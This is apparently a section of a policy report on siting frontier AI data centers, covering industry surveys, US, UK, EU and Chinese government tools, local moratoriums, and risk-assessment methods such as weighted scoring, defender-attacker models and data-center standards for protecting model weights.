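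### What surveys of the industry show

For its *2026 Data Center Power Report Mid-Year Pulse* (2026), Bloom Energy asked 156 people who make decisions about data centers to rank 13 factors in choosing a site. Power availability was in the top three for 51%, fiber for 32%, and land and local regulations for 30% each. Bloom did not publish scores for the other nine. Business Wire reported that 84% had put power in their top three in Bloom's survey a year earlier. Power may have become less dominant, but a different mix of respondents could also explain the fall.

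Lawyers at Foley & Lardner surveyed just over 100 US developers, suppliers and operators for the *2026 Data Center Development Report* (Farris, Conrad and colleagues, 2026). Of the respondents, 48% named energy availability as one of the greatest obstacles to development. Only 9% chose geopolitical disruption, though 16% expected it to be a major obstacle by 2030. Respondents could not choose security because it was not among the 14 obstacles listed, although advances in quantum computing were.

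Companies that use AI computing pay more attention to security. Flexential's *State of AI Infrastructure Report 2026* (2026) asked 354 senior IT managers to choose up to three factors that influence where they run AI. Power cost came first at 55%, followed by data rules at 47% and security at 46%. Flexential rents out data-center space, and most of these managers were choosing where to place their computing, not where to build a campus.

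People who run data centers also worry about attackers. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data-center professionals, 61% ranked human threats as a risk, and these overtook ransomware as the top concern for the first time in ten years. The surveys may differ partly because different people answer them, since those who buy the land are often not those who later have to guard it.

### Where speed and security agree

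Many security precautions don't delay the opening of a data center. If a grid connection takes 30 months, a security team can spend the first three checking the neighbors, mapping fiber routes and designing the shielding. A developer saves a great deal by involving the team before settling the layout, because this avoids the expense of a delayed opening.

Remote land can help with both power and security. Large plots near strong power lines are often easier to find there, and such a plot may leave a kilometer of open ground around the halls. But workers and guards are harder to find.

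On-site power can save about a year compared with waiting for the grid, which is worth $9.6 billion at $0.8 billion a month. It also keeps the site running through a regional blackout, although a plant that relies on one gas pipeline could lose its fuel supply. In Bloom's 2026 survey, 61% of developers said their main response to a grid bottleneck would be to install on-site power, and only 12% said they would move to a site that already had power. A developer that brings its own power can choose land more freely for other reasons, including security.

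Conflict can also delay projects at a dangerous site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues originally ranked the UAE first for returns, mainly because projects there moved quickly. In their scenario of a short war, with a six-month delay, higher construction costs and a modest insurance premium, returns in the UAE fall to 1.7% below those in the United States. With a year's delay and higher costs, they fall to 7.8% below.

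## How governments steer sites

Governments rarely pick the site of a private AI data center, but they can make a place faster, cheaper or impossible to build on.

| Tool | Example | Role of security |
|---|---|---|
| Offering land | US Energy Department leases at nuclear sites | Mostly a by-product of large plots that already have guards |
| Speeding permits | US order of July 2025; Britain's AI Growth Zones | Absent from the tests that most large projects use to qualify |
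| Attaching conditions | US order of January 2025, since revoked | A condition of the lease |
| Designating sites as critical | "Critical defense facilities" in the US; critical national infrastructure in Britain | The purpose, but it usually comes after the developer has chosen a site |
| Refusing permission | County moratoriums | Absent; the usual concerns are power, water and cost |

### The January 2025 order

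Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on their land where a company could build and run a frontier AI data center by the end of 2027.

The order lists ten characteristics of a good site, including suitable terrain, nearby transmission lines, clean air and fast telecommunications. Only the tenth concerns security, and it required the departments to avoid land where building a data center would compromise a competing national security interest. The list does not cover risks to the data center itself from spies, attackers or neighbors.

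Security mattered more once companies applied. Each applicant had to submit a security plan, including rules on who could enter, and the plan was one of 16 factors in choosing a winner. The winner's lease would then have required it to:

- follow government-selected standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which covered model weights;
- work with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of models developed or run at the site;
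- report its investors, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds;
- give the government access to the models for national security work, at market rates or better.

The rule on investors would have covered small foreign stakes that CFIUS can't always review. But the departments had to impose these terms only as far as they judged them in the public interest, so the final leases could have been weaker.

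### What survived

President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the Energy Department had chosen a developer for any of its sites. He replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025).

| Term in the January order | In the July order |
|---|---|
| Federal land for AI data centers | Kept |
| Security plans and standards | Dropped |
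| Government evaluation of models | Dropped |
| Reporting and limiting investors | Dropped, though CFIUS and state ownership laws still apply |
| New clean power to match the site's demand | Dropped |
| Full operation by the end of 2027 | Dropped |

The July order mainly speeds up permits for "Qualifying Projects." A data center qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A gigawatt campus easily meets the first two conditions, so its developer doesn't have to show that the site is secure.

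Qualifying projects can get lighter environmental reviews and a published permit schedule. They may also get federal loans, grants or tax incentives. The order presumes that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to trigger a full environmental review. A $44 billion campus could receive almost $22 billion and still fall under that presumption.

The order also lets the military lease land on its bases, subject to "security and force protection considerations," which are probably meant to protect the base more than the tenant.

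Federal agencies can still write security terms into individual leases. Developers can build on private land instead, so they will accept these terms only if the terms cost less than the advantage of using federal land. If each month saved is worth $0.8 billion, a federal site that opened three months sooner would be worth an extra $2.4 billion to a developer, enough to pay for extensive shielding and many guards. The government would have very little leverage if its site saved no time.

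### The Energy Department's sites

In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 possible sites for AI data centers on its land (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, Department of Energy, 2025). It wanted places with existing energy infrastructure where companies could build quickly. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* set a goal of starting construction by the end of 2025 and opening by the end of 2027.

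The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) responded in May with *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025). It advised the Department of Energy to put security first when choosing sites, because AI data centers would become prime targets for theft and sabotage. It called for joint security research between the department and its tenants, and for controls beyond ordinary commercial standards. It also asked for faster and more predictable environmental reviews.

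The US Department of Energy chose four sites in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* describes them as well suited to large data centers and new power generation. The department later added Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio.

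| Site | Plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Paducah | 1.8-gigawatt campus | Developer chosen in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Portsmouth | Data center with its own power | Announced in March 2026 |
| Savannah River | 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site power | Company chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge | Two plots, of 95 and 150 acres | Department turned down all proposals for now |
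| Idaho | At least 44,000 acres on offer | Selection was due in December 2025; no announcement is widely known |

The plan for Paducah is the most detailed. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names the investment firm Brookfield as the developer of a campus costing more than $100 billion. The power company NextEra would build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, but Kentucky regulators must first approve the power agreement. The department says it chose Paducah for its transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber and available land.

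At Savannah River, the engineering contractor Amentum plans to start with gas power and switch to nuclear later, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). The agency, part of the Energy Department, says that any lease will depend on safety and security evaluations, among other approvals, but does not describe what those evaluations will cover.

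The Department of Energy has passed over Oak Ridge, at least for now. It told Hellbender Press that it would concentrate on completing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, and gave no other reason (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, 2026). One of the two Oak Ridge plots included 83 acres of a national historical park, on the site of a plant that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs.

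Idaho has the most land on offer. *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* puts it at 44,000 acres, while *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, puts it at up to 100,000. According to Hogan Lovells, the Energy Department told applicants that its top priorities were rapid deployment and teams with the money and partners to finish the job. The department would not supply electricity, water rights or fiber, so it has little to offer in exchange for strict security terms.

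*DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists "secure, scalable" infrastructure among the Department of Energy's objectives for the Idaho site, but the only preference it singles out is for projects that include new nuclear power. For Oak Ridge, the department favored companies with a record of building large data centers or energy projects, according to FedScoop.

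The department had not named a developer for any of the five sites by the end of 2025, when it had hoped construction would begin. Paducah's 2031 date is for the whole campus, so some buildings could open earlier, but none now looks likely to open by the end of 2027.

These sites may still be safer than ordinary business parks. Paducah covers roughly 3,550 acres, according to *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026). A building in the middle of a square that size would be about 1.2 miles from the boundary, far enough to weaken emanations considerably. Nuclear sites also have guards, and many people nearby hold or once held security clearances.

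The department expects the nuclear cleanup at Paducah to last until 2065, so contractors would be demolishing buildings and treating groundwater next to the data center for its whole working life. The campus also needs about 8,000 construction workers. Unless the lease requires separate fences and gates for the data center and the cleanup, the large plot may protect the data center less than its size suggests.

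### Critical status

Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), is mostly about nuclear power, but it also directs the energy secretary to begin the process of designating AI data centers as critical defense facilities, "where appropriate." This provision covers data centers at Energy Department facilities and those "operated in coordination with" them, so a private campus elsewhere might qualify if it worked closely with a national laboratory. The order does not designate any data center.

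The term comes from a law on protecting the power grid. It describes places that are important to national defense and vulnerable to losing electricity from an outside supplier. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order utilities to protect or restore the power lines and plants that serve them. The designation can therefore help keep a data center running, but it does not require the data center to hire guards, vet its staff or protect its model weights.

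If the US government officially called a data center a defense facility, that could also make it easier for an enemy to find a legal reason to attack it in wartime. The label would not settle whether an attack was legal, but it would weaken a claim that the building was purely civilian.

The Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act (H.R. 8711) would have the US cybersecurity agency identify critical data centers. It would reach many more sites than the executive order, which is limited to data centers with a link to the Energy Department. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

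Designation under the bill would affect where developers build only if they knew the criteria in advance and expected the status to bring duties or benefits. If the agency listed only the most important data centers already running, the list would help with guarding them but would come too late to keep them off a flood plain or away from a busy road. Attackers could also use a published list to identify the most important sites.

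### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain uses AI Growth Zones to speed up data center construction and has a separate program for security. The government announced the zones in January 2025 and offers help there with planning permission and grid connections. Applicants had to show they could get at least 500 megawatts by 2030. The first zone is at Culham in Oxfordshire, beside the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and later ones are in northeast England, Wales and Scotland. The government plans to discount electricity in some zones from 2027, with the largest discount in Scotland, where wind farms often produce more than the grid can carry south.

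Britain's security program began in September 2024, when the government declared data centers critical national infrastructure. This status gives operators closer contact with the security agencies and a team of officials to coordinate the response to an attack or outage. A bill introduced in November 2025 would also require operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents. But the status applies nationwide, so it gives developers no incentive to choose safer sites.

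The European Union plans to help pay for "AI gigafactories," each with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips. A first call for interest in 2025 drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. In describing the program, the European Commission emphasizes power capacity, efficient use of energy and water, and reduced dependence on foreign technology. EU funding rules also allow the Commission to exclude foreign-controlled companies for security reasons, but they provide little security guidance on where to build.

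China's government does more to direct computing to particular regions. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, launched in 2022, set up eight national hubs containing ten data center clusters. Four of the hubs are in Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, which have cheap power and land but are far from the big coastal cities. The government wanted the eastern clusters to serve nearby users and the western ones to take work that can tolerate delay, such as storage and offline processing, a category that AI training fits well.

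The program's main aims were to save energy and develop poorer provinces, but it also has military side effects. Data centers in Gansu or Ningxia are much farther from foreign ships and aircraft in the Pacific than those in Shanghai are. But the government aimed to put at least 60% of new computing capacity in the eight hubs by 2025, so an enemy would know roughly where to look. Western sites also need very long fiber routes to reach the east.

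### Moratoriums and the argument about going abroad

American states and counties can also keep data centers out. ArentFox Schiff reports that legislators in 30 states introduced more than 300 data center bills in the first weeks of 2026, and that the emphasis moved from attracting projects to regulating them. Some of the bills, including one in New York, proposed a statewide pause. Besides restricting foreign owners, Florida's new law confirms that local governments can reject data centers and requires those of 50 megawatts or more to pay the full cost of their electricity service.

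A moratorium stops new approvals for a fixed time, usually so that officials can write rules. Anderson and Roane counties, which contain Oak Ridge, adopted two-year moratoriums in 2026, but these do not apply inside Oak Ridge because the city has its own planning rules. Hellbender Press also reports that the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a Knoxville environmental group, wants an 18-month national moratorium to settle rules on transparency, pollution, cost and risk.

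Critics of such limits say they will drive computing abroad, where the United States has less control over it. CNAS similarly warned that slow permits and scarce power would increasingly encourage companies to build critical AI infrastructure in other countries.

The argument that moratoriums push data centers abroad is weak for a single county. A developer turned away from Anderson County can try the next county or state, which is usually quicker and cheaper than going to Europe. No frontier training site is widely known to have moved abroad because of a county moratorium.

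A national pause would probably lead some developers to leave the country, even though they could do some of the preparation during the pause and President Trump has threatened to tax companies that build abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US project takes 24 months. Adding 18 months would bring that to 42, as long as a project in Germany and eight months longer than one in Britain. Many local bans at once could also drive developers abroad if they covered most of the places where power will soon be available.

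Local bans may also change which American sites developers use. County zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land, so widespread moratoriums could make federal sites like Paducah more attractive. They could equally lead developers to choose a site hastily, with worse flood risk or closer neighbors.

### Claims of Chinese influence

In June 2026 Republican lawmakers called on the FBI to investigate opposition to data centers as a Chinese influence campaign (Collins, 2026, *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*). Their request does not show that such a campaign exists, and neither does China's obvious motive, which is that slower construction in the United States would help Chinese AI companies catch up.

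The Gladstone report's earlier allegation of Chinese-funded lawsuits adds little because it doesn't identify a lawsuit whose funding readers could check. Bank records or evidence of who paid the lawyers would be much stronger. American law also requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register, so investigators could look for a failure to register.

There is better evidence that much of the opposition is domestic. Collins notes that Republicans lead 55% of it. The figure matches a 2025 count by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, which found that Republicans made up 55% of the elected officials who had publicly opposed projects in their districts. It also identified 142 local groups in 24 states. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, an unlikely ally of Beijing, signed the state's law strengthening local vetoes.

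Residents also have their own reasons to object. Around Oak Ridge, they worry about electricity bills, water and the environment. These concerns don't rule out foreign involvement, since an influence campaign works best when it amplifies a real grievance. China could be paying for some posts or lawsuits even if most opponents have never had contact with it.

A lawsuit's complaint about an aquifer could still be true even if the suit were proven to have Chinese funding. The developer would still have to answer the complaint to get its permit, and officials who treated every objector as a foreign agent would probably strengthen local opposition.

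## Combining the risks in one assessment

A developer comparing two plots might know the wait for power in months, the flood risk as a yearly probability, and the host government's powers only as a list of laws. The usual way to combine such different information is a weighted sum. The developer scores each site from 0 (worst) to 10 (best) on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the criterion's importance, and adds up the results.

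| Criterion | Weight | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Natural hazards | 0.2 | 8 | 7 |
| Jurisdiction | 0.3 | 1 | 9 |
| Weighted sum | | 6.9 | 6.6 |

Site A ranks first, although its government might be able to enter the halls and copy the model weights without a court order. Its early grid connection makes up for this risk in the total score but does nothing to prevent such access. Even with a jurisdiction score of 0, Site A would tie with Site B.

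Small changes in the weights can reverse the result. If the weight for power falls to 0.47 and the weight for jurisdiction rises to 0.33, Site B scores higher, at 6.7 to 6.6. Few developers could explain why power should be weighted at 0.5 rather than 0.47. The county scores by Esparza and colleagues also depend on chosen weights.

The scoring scale can also distort the ranking. Suppose Site A can get power in 24 months and Site B in 36, and the developer gives the fastest candidate a 10 and the slowest a 0. If the slowest candidate takes 48 months, Site B scores 5. If someone then adds a hopeless candidate with a 72-month wait, Site B's power score rises to 7.5 and its total to 7.85, so it beats Site A even though neither site has changed. A fixed scale, on which 0 always means the same number of months, avoids this problem.

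### When to set a minimum

A minimum score of 4 on every criterion would eliminate Site A and reverse the choice. Area Development's *Determining Facility Requirements for Mission-Critical Data Centers* (2013) advises companies to separate required features from preferred ones, and fatal flaws from those they can fix at reasonable cost.

A minimum requirement makes sense when no later spending can fix the weakness and no other advantage could make up for the harm. A government's ability to seize a developer's most sensitive model weights meets both conditions. A slow grid connection usually doesn't, because the developer may be able to install its own power. Low ground doesn't either if raising the transformers solves the flooding problem.

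Minimums have drawbacks too. A site scoring 3.9 fails and one scoring 4.1 passes, although nobody can judge a legal system that precisely. A condition a lawyer can check, such as "officials need a court order to enter," is better than a number. Too many minimums may also leave nothing to choose from. If each of six independent minimums eliminates half the candidates, only one site in 64 passes them all.

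People who are rewarded for opening a data center early should not set the minimums. A developer's board could set them on the security team's advice before it sees any candidate sites, because a team that already wants a particular site can easily pick a threshold that the site meets. If most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as it might if model weights were stolen, the government has a good claim to set the minimums instead.

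### The threat formula

Scores rank sites but don't estimate losses. A common formula for losses from attacks is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In this formula, threat means the chance of an attack in a given year, vulnerability means the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. If the chance of an attack is 2% a year, its chance of success is 50%, and the resulting loss would be $10 billion, the risk is $100 million a year.

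The US Department of Homeland Security used this approach to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized it in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), which many later critics cite. He argued that the three numbers are subjective and often depend on each other, and that the results can't show where money would reduce risk most. Risks calculated this way also can't be added across sites. If two sites hold the same model and its theft would cost $50 billion, stealing it from both would not cost $100 billion.

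Cox's most important objection is that an adversary reacts to defenses, so its choice of target has no fixed probability. Multiplying the chance by the damage works reasonably well for floods, because raising the transformers at one site doesn't make the river more likely to flood another. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also concluded that simple multiplication fails when the three terms depend on each other. It found the department's methods adequate for decisions about natural disasters but not yet for anything else.

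Past attacks can also be a poor guide. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows why, using invented records for two methods of attack.

| Attackers | Successes with method 1 | Successes with method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

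Method 2 works better for both groups, and its total looks low only because elite attackers rarely used it. A defender who sees only the totals would guard against method 1. This would push elite attackers toward method 2, and their success rate would almost double.

Defenders of the formula, led by Barry Ezell, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what attackers know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have. They also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that expert forecasts of political conflict are slightly worse than random guesses. That claim is too strong, because some people in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments did much better than chance. But those tournaments used questions with clear public answers, and a secret plan to rob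 one data center is much harder to forecast.

The formula is still a useful checklist. The National Research Council thought its three terms were generally suitable for organizing information. A developer can ask who might attack, whether they would succeed and how much harm would result, but need not multiply the answers.

### How defenses move an attack

Suppose a developer keeps the same model at an eastern and a western site, and a foreign intelligence service will try to steal it from one of them. A successful theft would cause $50 billion in losses. The developer can afford to lower the chances of success by a total of 30 percentage points across the two sites, and each point costs the same at either site.

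| Use of the budget | Chance of success, east | Chance of success, west | Where the spies go | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 30% | East | $20 billion |
| All in the east | 10% | 30% | West | $15 billion |
| 20 points east, 10 west | 20% | 20% | Either | $10 billion |

A planner who assumed that the spies would always choose the eastern site would spend the whole budget there and expect the loss to fall to $5 billion. The spies would choose the western site instead, and the expected loss would be $15 billion.

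In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) derived the general rule for a simplified version of the problem. A defender should concentrate money on the sites where it prevents the most damage when the threat is chance events, but spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an adversary.

Some attackers can't easily switch to another site. Iran could not have sent the drones that hit Bahrain to Ohio instead, and a local protester may care about only one data center. Strengthening a site against such attackers reduces the total risk. An attacker can also change methods without changing sites, for example by bribing a technician after the developer has secured the network.

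### Defender–attacker models

A defender–attacker model includes the adversary's reaction in the calculation. For each defense the developer could afford, the analyst finds the attack that would do the most damage, then picks the defense that keeps this worst case smallest. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, also describe a three-step version, which adds the operator's response after the attack:

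lowest cost over defenses of [highest cost over attacks of (lowest cost over ways to run what is left)]

For example, an imaginary campus needs 1,000 megawatts of power. It has an 800-megawatt substation, a 300-megawatt substation and 300 megawatts of gas turbines. The attacker can completely disable any unprotected power source and always chooses the most damaging targets.

| Defense | Power left after one source fails | Power left after two fail |
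|---|---|---|
| None | 600 MW | 300 MW |
| Another 300 MW gas plant | 900 MW | 600 MW |
| Full protection for the large substation | 1,100 MW | 800 MW |

In both cases, protecting the large substation is better than adding a gas plant. The operator can then limit the loss by pausing a training run and using the remaining power to serve customers.

This method also avoids a weakness of ranked lists of assets, which is that the best pair may not include the best single choice. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town buying bomb-disposal trucks. One truck belongs in the center, but two may work best in two other places. A developer choosing sites for two backup copies should likewise compare pairs of sites.

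These models assume that the attacker knows the system well. Brown and colleagues consider this prudent because a less informed attacker can't do more damage. Their exercises also found that public sources often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack. They recommend repeating the analysis for attackers with different resources. An AI developer could use the five RAND security levels to set that range.

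The main limitation of worst-case analysis is that it doesn't show how likely an attack is, so it can't determine how to divide spending between fences and flood protection. Zhuang and Bier (2007) proposed a model for dividing money between protection against terrorism and natural disasters that accounts for how the attacker responds. Some spending helps with both, since a spare transformer is useful after a tornado or a bombing. Brown and Cox favor this kind of resilience, but it mainly helps keep the data center running.

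### What existing standards require

ISO (2024) publishes ISO/IEC 22237-2, an international standard for data center buildings. Its location clause covers geography, natural hazards, neighboring activities and utilities, and the standard describes its purpose as supporting availability. The certification company TÜV NORD uses more specific criteria when it certifies data centers against the ISO series. TÜV NORD's *Trusted Site Infrastructure* (2024) has four levels, of which the top two include these rules:

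| Danger | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Structural protection if the site is in a 100-year floodplain | Site above the 100-year flood level |
| Explosive plants, stores and pipelines | 250 meters away, or structural protection | 250 meters away |
| Main roads and railways | 75 meters away, or other measures | 100 meters away, or other measures |
| Neighbors at risk of attack | Avoid | Avoid |

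Even a site that meets the top level could have nearly a 14% chance of flooding within 15 years.

TIA-942, a widely used standard from the US Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), also includes site location among its minimum requirements, according to TIA. Its latest revision made the site selection annex, previously informative, binding for anyone who claims to meet the standard, according to Accuris' *TIA-942 Revision C of Data Center Infrastructure Standard*.

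Control PE-23 in NIST's security catalog, SP 800-53, directs organizations to plan a facility's location "considering physical and environmental hazards." NIST's explanation, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *PE-23 Facility Location*, lists floods and earthquakes alongside terrorism and vandalism. But the control is easy to miss. FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection*, from the US program that approves cloud services for government use, doesn't assign PE-23 to any of its required sets of controls. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has so far adapted three of NIST's physical controls for AI data centers, and PE-23 isn't one of them.

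These rules deal mostly with accidents and damage. The TÜV NORD criteria and NIST's explanation of PE-23 cover electromagnetic interference entering a site, but not emanations that a neighbor could pick up. TÜV NORD's distance from roads is meant to protect against trucks with dangerous cargo, not people watching the gate. Its location criteria don't cover a host government's powers, foreign-owned property next door or long-range weapons, and they are no stricter for a site that may later hold a much more capable model.

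More specific standards may follow. The government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Speakers at a July workshop were due to present a federal framework for AI data center security and a RAND standard for SL3, according to NIST's agenda (2026).

### A practical order of assessment

A developer can avoid most of these problems by working in four steps:

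1. **Exclude.** Write a few pass-or-fail conditions for the site's intended use before looking at candidates, and drop every site that fails one.
2. **Compare.** Put the remaining sites side by side in months, dollars and yearly chances, without a total score. For attacks, describe the worst that an attacker at each security level could do after studying the defenses. Drop any site that is worse than another in every respect.
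3. **Price.** For each remaining weakness, estimate the cost of the cheapest fix, including any delay, and use the break-even rule to decide whether it is worthwhile. Record who accepted each weakness that will remain.
4. **Set triggers.** List the events that will reopen the decision, and agree on a response to each.

Developers can often settle a choice that looks difficult on risk scores by pricing the risks in dollars. Suppose one site has a substation beside a public road, and an otherwise identical site has a sheltered substation but opens two months later. If delay costs $0.8 billion a month, the later site costs $1.6 billion more. If a $5 million wall can protect the exposed substation without delaying the opening, the developer should choose the earlier site and build the wall.

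Most responses to a trigger concern what is inside the building.

| Event | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A foreign company buys the adjoining plot | Report the purchase to CFIUS and retest the shielding |
| The host country passes a broader access law | Move the keys and the most sensitive weights abroad |
| A model turns out far more capable than expected | Move it to a better-protected site before training continues |
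| War becomes likely | Copy essential data to a distant region and remove the local weights |
| A new campus connects to the same pipeline | Check whether backup power still works in a shortage |

These responses need preparation. An operator can move a model only if another site has room for it, and the host country's export controls might block the transfer.

### Training, serving and storage

The same two sites can rank differently for different uses.

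| Use | What should exclude a site | What matters most among the rest | Site A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the most sensitive model | A host that can enter without a court order; halls that can't be shielded | Enough power on one campus; neighbors | B |
| Serving a small public model | Very little | Early power; cost of outages | A |
| Storing encrypted weights | Exposure to the same disaster as the original | Physical protection; access in an emergency | Depends on where the original is |

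Serving the most sensitive model requires the same exclusions as training it, because the chips need the unencrypted weights in both cases. A campus that will later switch from one use to another should meet the stricter conditions from the start.

Site A's main advantage, its power supply, matters little for storage because encrypted drives need hardly any power. But if the developer trains at Site B and keeps the backup there too, a fire could destroy both the original and the backup. Site A could hold the backup if the key never goes there and the developer keeps a third copy in case the government seizes the drives. No score for a single site can capture this, because a backup's value depends on where the other copies are.

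### Measurements, judgments and secrets

| Kind of input | Examples | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Elevation, distance to the road, past outages, electricity prices | Surveys and public records |
| Expert judgment | Whether a host would use its powers; the chance of an attack; the harm from stolen weights | Several specialists, asked separately |
| Secret | Government threat ratings, emanations from AI chips, exact cable routes, plans for future models | Governments, chipmakers, fiber companies and the developer itself |

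Other people can check measurements for errors, but two honest experts can disagree tenfold about the chance of an attack. The developer should therefore enter each judgment as a range and see whether the choice of site changes within it. If it doesn't, more research is pointless because, as Brown and Cox point out, information that can't change a decision has no value. If the choice does change, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the range.

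The same approach applies when the missing information is secret. A developer that can't find out how far its chips' signals carry could plan for the highest plausible distance. If that would require too much shielding, it could ask the chipmaker for measurements under a confidentiality agreement.

The finished assessment also needs protection, because a list of accepted weaknesses would help an attacker choose a target. But Brown and Cox note that credible information about defenses can discourage an attack. A developer might therefore tell outsiders that it has guards and tests its shielding, but share the list of weaknesses with only a few people.
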